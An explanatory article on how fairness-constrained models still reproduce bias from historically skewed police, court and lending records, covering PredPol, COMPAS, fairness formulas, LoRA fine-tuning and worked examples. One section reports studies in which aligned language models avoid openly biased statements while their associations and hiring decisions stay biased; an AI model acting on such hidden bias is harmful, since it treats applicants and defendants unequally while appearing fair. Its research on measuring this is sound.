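# Why fairness-constrained models can still reproduce bias when fine-tuned on historically biased data

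## Fairness constraints, fine-tuning and biased records

A fairness constraint requires a machine-learning model to keep some statistic equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The statistic might be the share of each group that the model predicts to be high risk, and the groups might differ by race, sex or another protected attribute. Developers use these constraints because a model trained on past decisions also learns any inequality that shaped them. But a model can satisfy its constraint and still treat the groups unequally in use, often because the developer checked the constraint on the same historical records used to train the model. Arrest records are the standard example, since they reflect where police officers went as well as what people did.

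The crime-prediction software PredPol shows how a model can pass a fairness check that leaves open whether its outcomes are biased. Developed by professors at the University of California, Los Angeles and released in 2011, the program uses the time, place and type of past crime reports to mark boxes of 500 by 500 feet where it expects crime during the next shift. Three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the underlying algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers were randomly assigned a map of twenty boxes drawn by either the algorithm or a police analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. By that test the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the paper acknowledges that the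 test could not show whether the arrests were biased under both.

*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, covers 5.9 million predictions that PredPol sent to 38 American law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. Areas with many predictions also tended to have high arrest rates, which suggests that the software mostly sent officers where they already went. The evidence is mostly about where the software predicted crime, and much less about what officers then did. The Markup's account of its method (2021) reports that, in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction.

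PredPol never ran under a fairness constraint, so its record alone cannot show that constraints fail. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) developed a constrained version and tested it on crime records from Indianapolis. Two of its authors had co-founded PredPol. Without the constraint, the model would have given Hispanic residents two to four times as much patrol per head as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The constraint moved the hotspots and brought patrol levels close to even, although they stayed 20 to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents for aggravated assault and burglary.

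The constraint also lowered the model's measured accuracy. The unconstrained model scored 30 to 250% higher on an index of how many later recorded incidents fell inside the marked areas. If biased arrests had inflated the record in minority neighbourhoods, some of the lost accuracy was only accuracy at reproducing the bias. But if residents of those neighbourhoods really were victims of crime more often, the constraint would have taken patrols away from people who needed them. Mohler and colleagues point out both possibilities and leave the choice open, because it depends on the city and the model's input data. The company did not adopt the change. Its chief executive told The Markup that it would have reduced the protection of vulnerable neighbourhoods.

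### What the rules require

Three fairness rules recur in this literature. In the formulas below, S is a person's group (a or b), Y is the outcome (for example, 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not) and Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 if it flags the person as high risk). P(… | …) is the share of people meeting the condition after the bar who also meet the condition before it.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag equal shares of each group:

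P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

Equal opportunity requires that, among people with the favourable outcome, the model treat equal shares of each group favourably. In crime prediction the favourable outcome is not offending, and favourable treatment means that the model leaves the person unflagged:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, S = b)

In papers on lending or hiring, the same rule usually has ones in place of the zeros, because a 1 there stands for a good outcome, such as repaying a loan.

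Equalised odds requires equal error rates both for people who have the outcome and for people who do not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

These rules can conflict. Suppose each group has 100 members, and 20 people in group a and 40 in group b go on to reoffend. A model that predicts perfectly flags exactly those people. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds because it makes no errors, but it violates demographic parity. A model that flags 30 people in each group satisfies demographic parity, but it must flag at least 10 people in group a who would not reoffend and miss at least 10 in group b who would. Which model is fairer depends a good deal on whether the 20 and 40 reflect actual reoffending or closer policing of group b.

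A developer can rarely find that out from the data. Equal opportunity and equalised odds both refer to the true outcome, Y, but the training set holds only a recorded label, such as an arrest. Blum and Stangl (2019) model this problem in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Their learner sees only the biased sample, so it has to check the fairness rule on that sample too. Demographic parity needs no outcome label, so the Indianapolis penalty, a version of demographic parity, could shift patrols without anyone knowing the true crime rates. However, the penalty pushes towards equal patrols even where those rates differ.

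### Training under a constraint

To train a model is to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until a loss becomes small. The loss L(w) measures how far the predictions of a model with parameters w fall from the recorded labels. Let g(w) be the gap between the groups, for example the share of group a that the model flags minus the share of group b. Constrained training then means:

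minimise L(w), subject to −ε ≤ g(w) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05 the two shares may differ by at most five percentage points. The other common method drops the strict limit and adds the gap to the loss as a penalty:

minimise L(w) + χ · g(w)²

The weight χ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Mohler and colleagues used this second form, with a penalty that summed the squared differences in patrol per person between every pair of racial groups.

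Either method can miss its target for a purely technical reason. A model either flags a person or does not, and standard training algorithms cannot work with such a jump, so developers replace it with a smooth curve. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) show that the curve can satisfy the fairness limit while the actual decisions do not. On two benchmark datasets, one on income and one on law students, models trained with a commonly used S-shaped curve fell well short of the fairness level the constraint required, while a much steeper version of the curve brought them very close to it. They also found that a heavier penalty did not always shrink the gap. Counting whom the model flags in the training data reveals this kind of failure.

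Biased records cause a subtler failure, which occurs even when the constraint holds exactly. In both formulas, L(w) measures the distance to the recorded labels. Among the models the constraint allows, training therefore picks the one that best reproduces the records.

Developers can try to reduce bias at three stages. They can change the data before training (pre-processing), for instance by giving some records more weight or by correcting crime counts for under-reporting. They can change the training itself (in-processing), as fairness constraints do. Or they can adjust a finished model's outputs (post-processing), for instance by setting a different risk threshold for each group. None of these is reliable on every dataset. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several data and training methods on crime figures from Bristol and found that they often failed.

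The difference between correcting the data and constraining the training matters especially for crime records, because a fairness penalty leaves the records unchanged, whereas a correction tries to estimate the crimes missing from them. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, compared the two approaches in Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. One model was penalised for the gap in predicted crimes per head between minority and white residents. The other used local poverty, unemployment and similar figures to estimate what fraction of crimes the police had recorded, then predicted the total inferred from that fraction.

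For each combination of city, fairness measure and minority group, the researchers counted an improvement if unfairness was more than 5% lower than in a model with no correction. For property crime, the penalty improved 58% of these combinations and the under-reporting model improved 69%. For violent crime, the penalty improved 71% and the under-reporting model 85%. The penalty more often produced the larger reduction in unfairness for violent crime, but it also made predictions much less accurate. In Austin, the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.201 to 0.090 with the penalty, compared with 0.151 for the under-reporting model. It is hard to say how much either approach helped in reality, because nobody observed the true crimes, and the accuracy score and three of the four fairness measures were calculated from recorded crime instead.

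### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

The crime models above learn from scratch on a single dataset, while language models learn in stages. During pretraining, a developer trains a network with millions or billions of parameters to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a specific task, such as sorting comments into toxic and harmless ones or making predictions from a table of personal records. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, a 2026 study of fairness in software, fine-tuned language models on such tables and reported better results when the researchers debiased the table first.

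Full fine-tuning may change every parameter, which takes a lot of computing power and memory for a large model. Many developers therefore use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest fixed. The most common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the network stores its parameters in a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

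Freezing W could preserve the original model's fairness or its bias, but the predictions come from the sum W + BA, so training BA can change either. Evidence on how LoRA affects fairness is mixed. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that models with low ranks tended to keep the toxicity that fine-tuning was supposed to remove, and were less accurate for under-represented groups. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no consistent pattern of LoRA doing worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA looked less fair in some of its image tests, but the difference disappeared with a stronger base model.

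### Three histories behind one phrase

"Fairness-constrained model" can describe models with quite different histories, and they fail for different reasons.

Sometimes the constraint is active while the model trains on the biased records, as in Indianapolis. The model can then satisfy the constraint on the records but violate it for the people to whom the police or a court will apply it, because the records misdescribe them. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists this among the standard criticisms of group fairness rules. However, Blum and Stangl prove that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best possible classifier from data that wrongly mark down a disadvantaged group, provided that the groups truly have equal rates of the outcome and several other conditions hold.

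In other cases a developer debiases a model, and someone later fine-tunes it on new data without a fairness constraint, so nothing in the new loss preserves the earlier correction. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) used this sequence to test whether a single round of debiasing could serve many later tasks. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) notes that a model may lose its debiasing, just as neural networks can lose other things they learned earlier. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that changes made to a model before fine-tuning had little effect on its bias afterward, which suggests that the fine-tuning data is the main source.

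Developers train chatbots to avoid biased statements as part of alignment, and users then ask them to make predictions or decisions. This training targets what a model says, but the associations behind its decisions can survive. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), alignment cut the rate at which models endorsed openly negative statements about Black people from 49.6% to 8.13%. But when models had to pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant things, alignment raised the share of biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites other studies that found the same split between what models say and the associations they make, and *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) compares it to people who sincerely reject prejudice but still act on it. The bias does not always disadvantage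 the groups one would expect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black applicants and penalised disabled ones. Developers also cannot assume that removing stereotypes from a model's language will make its decisions fairer, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) tests whether it does.

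### How data can be biased

Label bias means recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Censored data show outcomes only for people selected by an earlier decision. Police stop records, for example, contain nothing about people whom officers didn't stop. Under-representation means a group makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the target population, the people to whom the model will apply. A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute even after the developer deletes that attribute.

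Proxies undercut PredPol's defence of its software. The company argued that the software used no racial data and that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". A deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose department had stopped using the software, told The Markup that he would liken it to "policing bias-by-proxy".

Some of these faults do more damage than others. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) corrupted the training portions of seven datasets in controlled amounts and tested the resulting models on clean data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group did less harm than the literature had assumed, and far less than combining wrong labels with strong proxies. The models had no fairness constraint, so the experiment doesn't show which faults a constraint could repair. The ranking still makes sense.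 If people drop out of a group at random, those who remain have roughly the right mix of outcomes. Wrong labels change that mix, and a proxy lets the model apply the error to the whole group even when race is not among its inputs.

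## How police records differ from the crime that occurred

Wrong labels in crime data mostly arise before anyone trains a model. An offence enters a police dataset only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, and the police then record it. It counts against a person only if officers make an arrest, and it reaches a court only if a prosecutor files a charge. Offences drop out at every step, more of them for some groups and neighbourhoods than for others.

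### From offence to charge

Most recorded crimes begin with a call from the public. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of reports and police on the scene about 6%. But many victims never call. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks American households about crimes they have suffered, reported or not. Using its results, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations in 2024. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft, 73% for robbery and 69% for aggravated assault, but only 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, expect no help from the police, or consider the matter personal or trivial.

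These surveys are the main independent check on police records, and they are imprecise. The estimated share of robberies reported to the police rose from 42% to 73% in one year, when statisticians had split the sample in half to test a new questionnaire. The estimates also depend on the questions asked. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a violent victimisation rate for 2024 of 23.3 per 1,000 people using the old questionnaire and 28.7 using the new one.

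Racial differences in crime reporting vary between studies. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites American and British studies in which non-white victims were generally less likely to report crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a study in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25 to 33% for other pairings. Police conduct also affects whether people call. Isaac cites a study estimating that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

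Drug possession and many public-order offences have no victim to call the police, so the record depends heavily on where officers look. Isaac gives the example of New York, where police changed their enforcement strategy in the early 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Over the same period, annual arrests for this offence by the housing police, who patrolled public housing projects, rose from zero to 3,769. Public possession is very unlikely to have become 21 times as common in those years.

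When someone does call, the police still decide whether to record a crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez describe research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. Residents of racially mixed communities were less willing to report. Police agencies can also be missing from national data. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* covers 87.3% of enrolled agencies, although those agencies serve 96.2% of the population.

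An arrest depends on whether the victim can identify the offender, whether witnesses cooperate and how much effort the police put in. Charging is harder to study, but Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, give figures for defendants whom police arrested in the first half of 2009. At their first court appearance, 12.7% of Black defendants, 10.6% of Hispanic defendants and 7.3% of white defendants faced a violent felony charge. That charge made a person ineligible for supervised release whatever their risk score. The figures cannot separate differences in what people did from differences in how police and prosecutors treated them.

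### Who uses predictions in 2026

Two kinds of predictive system use police records. Place-based systems such as PredPol forecast where and when crime will occur, while person-based systems estimate the risk that a particular individual will offend or become a victim. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes an early person-based example, the Chicago police "heat list", which then held about 400 people. A police commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, at home to warn against committing further crimes. Courts also use person-based scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

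No one seems to have a reliable count of the police departments using either kind in 2026. A 2016 survey that Isaac cites found that more than 30 of the 50 largest American forces had deployed a predictive system or were exploring one. According to Blattman, Green and colleagues, over 90% of American agencies send extra patrols to high-crime streets, but a department can do this with a simple map of past crimes.

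Police still use prediction. The R Street Institute's July 2026 overview, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, treats both kinds as current policy options and describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that the US Border Patrol runs predictive units that analyse financial records and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In Britain, *Policing and AI*, from the academic network SPRITE+ Hub, lists hotspot prediction among the AI pilots and applications already under way.

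### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known comparison of police records with an independent estimate of crime comes from Oakland, California. To measure drug crime without using police data, Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. They then estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid laid over the city.

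"To Predict and Serve?" compared estimates of drug use in Oakland with police records of drug arrests in 2010. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with how many people lived in each area, while arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

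Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland drug records. Its predicted crime rate for square n on day t is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which the algorithm estimates from past crimes recorded there. The sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in the square, where tᵢ is the day of crime i. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that θ and ω determine, and the increase decays at rate ω. The formula uses no racial data, but it doesn't account for unrecorded crimes.

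Lum and Isaac produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often the algorithm flagged each square. It mostly flagged areas that already had too many arrests relative to estimated drug use. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. In another simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Once those extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm's confidence in its predictions for the squares it was already choosing kept increasing.

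The comparison depends on strong assumptions. The drug-use estimates come from a national survey, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, notes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that they assume people commit drug crimes where they live. The estimates also count users, while drug arrests include arrests for selling, which may be more concentrated than use. The 200-fold difference therefore does not measure police bias alone, although selling would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to account for all of it.

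PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests to make its predictions, and The Markup notes that the study did not examine any predictions the company had issued. Isaac replies that the researchers chose drug crime because they could check it against a health survey. He adds that a PredPol lobbyist, pitching to the San Francisco police, had listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. The lobbyist's pitch weakens the company's defence, but it doesn't show that software trained only on burglaries and robberies reported by victims would make the same mistake.

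### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested that case with data from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and asks whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, between 5 and 18% of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and between 13 and 33% of the victims had told the police.

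Differences in reporting of that size can reverse how two districts rank for crime. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, but only 13% of victims reported the crime, so the police would hear from about 2.3 victims per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims and 28% of them reported it, or about 3.6 per 100 residents. Kennedy looks more dangerous in the records, although Usaquén had more victims per head.

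Because no complete map of crime in Bogotá exists, the researchers simulated one. They generated crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then removed crimes at random until only the reported share was left. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of simulated data and had it choose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime on each of 189 days. They repeated this 50 times. When trained on all the simulated crimes, the model gave every district about the right number of hotspots, so any errors that appeared when it was trained only on reported crimes came from the reporting.

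Using only reported crimes, the model predicted on average 20.4% as many hotspots as it should have in Usaquén, and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. The amount of actual crime needed for a square to become a hotspot also varied by district. It was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, as in Kennedy. A much simpler model based on a moving average made similar errors.

Dividing each predicted crime rate by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hotspots per district closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong squares. The correction multiplies the rates for all squares in a district by the same number, while chance determines which squares have the most unreported crimes. If victims report 13% of crimes independently of one another, a square with ten crimes has about a one in four chance of recording none, and multiplying zero cannot recover the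 missing crimes. A better correction would need reporting rates for every square. Even the district rates are unreliable for this purpose, because victim surveys generally record where people live, not where the crime happened.

The simulation did not consistently disadvantage the poor. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, although it contains poor neighbourhoods, and the districts with too many hotspots ranged from working class to middle class. The study had no data on race. Its result shows that victim reports can misdirect patrols, but which groups are harmed will depend on the city.

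Where no survey exists, researchers have to look for gaps in the records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, but states that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime. Other studies treat the records as complete. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, incorrectly assumes that the police database contains every crime, and lists this assumption as a limitation. The simulation hides some of those crimes from its police, but it uses the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, so it omits the kind of variation that misdirected patrols in the Bogotá simulation.

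### Arrests for violent crime

Many criminologists trust records of serious violence much more than records of drug or public-order offences. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime. A field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), relied on serious violent offences partly because reports of them depend less on whether police are nearby. Victim surveys also support this view, because the racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe roughly matches the mix of people police arrest for violence. If police were arresting Black people for violence far out of proportion to their offending, the two should differ.

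Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, accept this evidence but argue that it concerns averages. Arrests could match offending overall and still be a poor guide to it in particular places or for particular crimes. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states had recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both Black or white. For each type of offence they calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest:

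| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested in every category, the opposite of what one might expect from the Oakland study. Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide figure for Black offenders.

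Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with more Black offenders because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less with investigations. Differences in how agencies record crime could also contribute. The researchers used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of the offender's race, but the estimated size and direction of that effect changed with the set of incidents they examined. For example, white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black.

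A model trained to predict rearrest would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are common in Memphis, because more of their offences don't lead to an arrest. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since few rapes lead to an arrest. A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate Black offending, and adjusted the labels accordingly, could make the errors worse.

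The evidence supports a limited version of the criminologists' view. For murder and rape, the racial gap in arrest rates was small, averaging two percentage points within states. Robbery and assault records are less reliable, though their errors are of a different kind from those in drug records. The figures cover only incidents known to the police, so they leave out the many rapes and assaults that victims never report. The dataset also records almost all Hispanic victims and most Hispanic offenders as white, so it can't show how police treat Hispanic people.

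Many risk tools predict arrests for a broader category of offences than violent crime, so police discretion can affect what they predict even if violent arrests are a perfect measure. The New York tool that Lum and Shah studied predicts rearrest for any felony. Police generated its training data at the height of the city's stop-and-frisk programme, and drug charges made up 30% of the felony arrests in that data, with weapons possession another 9%. Manhattan had 4.51 drug-related felony arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 white residents. Some of that difference may reflect behaviour, but these are the offences for which police discretion matters most.

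### The COMPAS dispute

A well-known argument about fairness in criminal justice rests on rearrest data. COMPAS is a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to assess defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who had not been rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups because people with similar scores were rearrested at similar rates.

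Both findings could be true at once. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and police later rearrest 50 in group a and 25 in group b. A tool flags 50 people in group a, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 25 in group b, of whom 15 are rearrested. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, which is the kind of equality the developer defended. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group a who are not rearrested, or 40%, and only 10 of the 75 in group b, or 13%. Researchers later proved that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the groups' rearrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

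The proof takes the rearrest rates as given, as did both sides of the dispute. Lum and Shah show that this can hide unequal policing. In their hypothetical example, half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend. Police rearrest all the Black reoffenders but only half the white ones, which produces the same rearrest rates as above, 50% and 25%. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly would satisfy equalised odds on the recorded labels, but it would flag Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. The rearrest data would look identical if Black defendants had reoffended twice as often as white defendants and police had caught every reoffender.

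## What a fairness constraint enforces when the labels are wrong

Lum and Shah's example assumed a tool that predicts rearrest perfectly. Real models make mistakes, and developers can measure those mistakes only against the recorded labels. A model can therefore satisfy equal opportunity or equalised odds exactly on the recorded labels but violate it when judged by who actually offended. Demographic parity avoids this problem but has others.

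### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 200 people in each group commit an offence. Police watch group B more closely. In A, they record 50 offenders and no innocent people. In B, they record 150 offenders and wrongly record 80 innocent people as offenders. The model tries to predict who will later be recorded, for example through a rearrest. In both groups, it flags 80% of the people who are later recorded and 10% of those who are not.

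| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people with a record | 40 of 50 (80%) | 184 of 230 (80%) |
| Flagged, among people without a record | 95 of 950 (10%) | 77 of 770 (10%) |
| Flagged, among innocent people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 136 of 800 (17%) |
| Flagged, among offenders | 55 of 200 (27.5%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |

Measured against the records, the model satisfies equalised odds perfectly, and therefore equal opportunity. But innocent people in group B are 1.7 times as likely to be on the list as innocent people in group A, and offenders in B are more than twice as likely to be on it as offenders in A. An audit that used the same records would not detect these gaps.

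One formula gives all four of the true rates:

share flagged = 0.10 + 0.70 × share with a record

The model flags 80% of people with a record and 10% of people without one. None of A's innocent members have a record, so the model flags 10% of them. In B, 10% of innocent members have a record, so the model flags 17% of them. The gap of 7 percentage points is 10% of the 70-point difference between the flagging rates for people with and without a record. That difference grows as the model gets better at predicting records, and the gap grows with it. If the model flagged 95% of people with a record and 2% of people without one, the gap would widen to 9.3 points.

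The example assumes that, among people with a record, the model flags the innocent as often as the guilty. This is plausible if recording errors depend on something in the model's inputs, such as whether a person lives in a neighbourhood that police patrol heavily. At the other extreme, the errors could be random, so that a wrongly recorded person looks like any other innocent person in the group.

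Random errors shrink the gap without removing it. Suppose a model flags 60% of people with a record and 20% of people without one. Everyone with a record in group A is an offender, and the errors are random, so the model must also flag 60% of the 150 offenders whom police missed, or 90 people. It flags 190 people without a record in A, so the other 100 are innocent, which is 12.5% of A's 800 innocent members. By the same reasoning, the model flags 15.6% of innocent members and 83.7% of offenders in group B, compared with 12.5% and 60% in A.

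Wrong labels can also make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. In one experiment on face images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 against clean labels.

### What demographic parity changes

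The model in the worked example flags 135 people in group A and 261 in group B. Demographic parity would require equal numbers, and one way to get them without knowing which records are wrong is to remove flags from B at random until 135 remain. The model would then flag about 8.8% of B's innocent members and 32% of its offenders, much closer to A's 10% and 27.5%.

Constrained training, however, would first remove the flags on people without a record, rather than removing flags at random, because the loss still measures the distance to the recorded labels. It would remove all 77 of those flags and 49 flags on people with a record. The remaining 135 flags would cover 5.9% of B's innocent members and 44% of its offenders. Innocent people in B would now be less likely to be flagged than those in A, but offenders in B would still be much more likely to be flagged than offenders in A. Demographic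 parity sets how many people a model flags in each group, but the records still determine which people it flags.

The equal offence rates matter even more. Suppose group B really has 400 offenders, but the records still show 150 offenders and 80 innocent people. The original model would flag 19.3% of B's innocent members and 36.3% of its offenders. Removing B's flags at random until 135 remain would reduce the share of innocent members flagged to 10%, the same as in group A, but it would also reduce the share of offenders flagged to 18.8%, compared with 27.5% in A. If the police used the flags to prevent crime, the victims of group B's offenders would get less protection than the victims of group A's.

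A developer who has only the records cannot tell whether group B has 200 offenders or 400. Demographic parity brings the groups closer together in one case and creates a new gap in the other.

When the true rates are equal across groups, a fairness rule that ignores the labels has a clear advantage over one that uses them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a bank that trains its model on increasingly mismeasured outcomes. Most methods that adjust a finished model's outputs failed to satisfy any of the group fairness rules. Only two approaches counteracted the bias: imposing demographic parity on the outputs and leaving the protected attribute out of the model.

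### When equal opportunity recovers the right model

Blum and Stangl's theorem is much more hopeful. It gives conditions under which a learner constrained by equal opportunity learns the same model it would have learned from correct labels, even when a large share of its labels are wrong.

In a lending example, repaying the loan is the favourable outcome, and group B, the disadvantaged group, makes up a fraction r of the population. Each group has a best classifier, the most accurate one possible given the available features. The two classifiers approve equal shares of their groups, and each decision has the same probability, η, of being wrong. The two groups therefore repay at equal rates.

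Group A's data are correct, while group B's are biased in two ways. First, the data include only a fraction β₊ of the people who would repay and a fraction β₋ of those who would default. Second, each included person who would repay is mislabeled as a defaulter at random, with probability ν. People who would default are never mislabeled.

Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate model on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the same data, is the best classifier if both of these conditions hold:

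(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If nobody is missing, β₊ and β₋ are both 1. The second condition then always holds, and the first becomes:

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

The constraint works best when group B is small and the best classifier is accurate. If B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constraint succeeds no matter how many of B's good borrowers are mislabeled as defaulters, as long as some are labeled correctly.

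Suppose the best classifier would approve 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and 90% of those in each group would repay. In A, 720 repay and 80 default. In B, 180 repay and 20 default, but half of the 180 are wrongly recorded as defaulters, so the records show 90 repayments and 110 defaults. An unconstrained learner will reject everyone in group B, because doing so reduces its recorded errors there from 110 to 90.

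Under equal opportunity, the learner can't reject all of B's good borrowers unless it also rejects all of A's. Rejecting them all would raise the errors in group A from 80 to 720 and avoid only 20 in group B, so the learner keeps the best classifier. In effect, group A's clean data protect group B from its own bad data. This protection would fail if group B made up 60% of the population and 80% of its good borrowers had the wrong label, because rejecting everyone in both groups would then give the fewest recorded errors.

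The best classifier also passes the fairness check on the biased data, so the constraint doesn't exclude it. Because the label errors are random, the good borrowers in B whose labels remain correct are a random sample of all good borrowers in B, and the classifier approves the same share of that sample as of all good borrowers in B.

Equalised odds can rule out a perfectly accurate model when the labels are wrong. Suppose every recorded defaulter in group A really is a defaulter, but some in group B are good borrowers. A classifier that predicts repayment perfectly would approve none of the recorded defaulters in group A and some of those in group B. Equalised odds doesn't allow this difference, because it requires equal approval rates for recorded defaulters in both groups.

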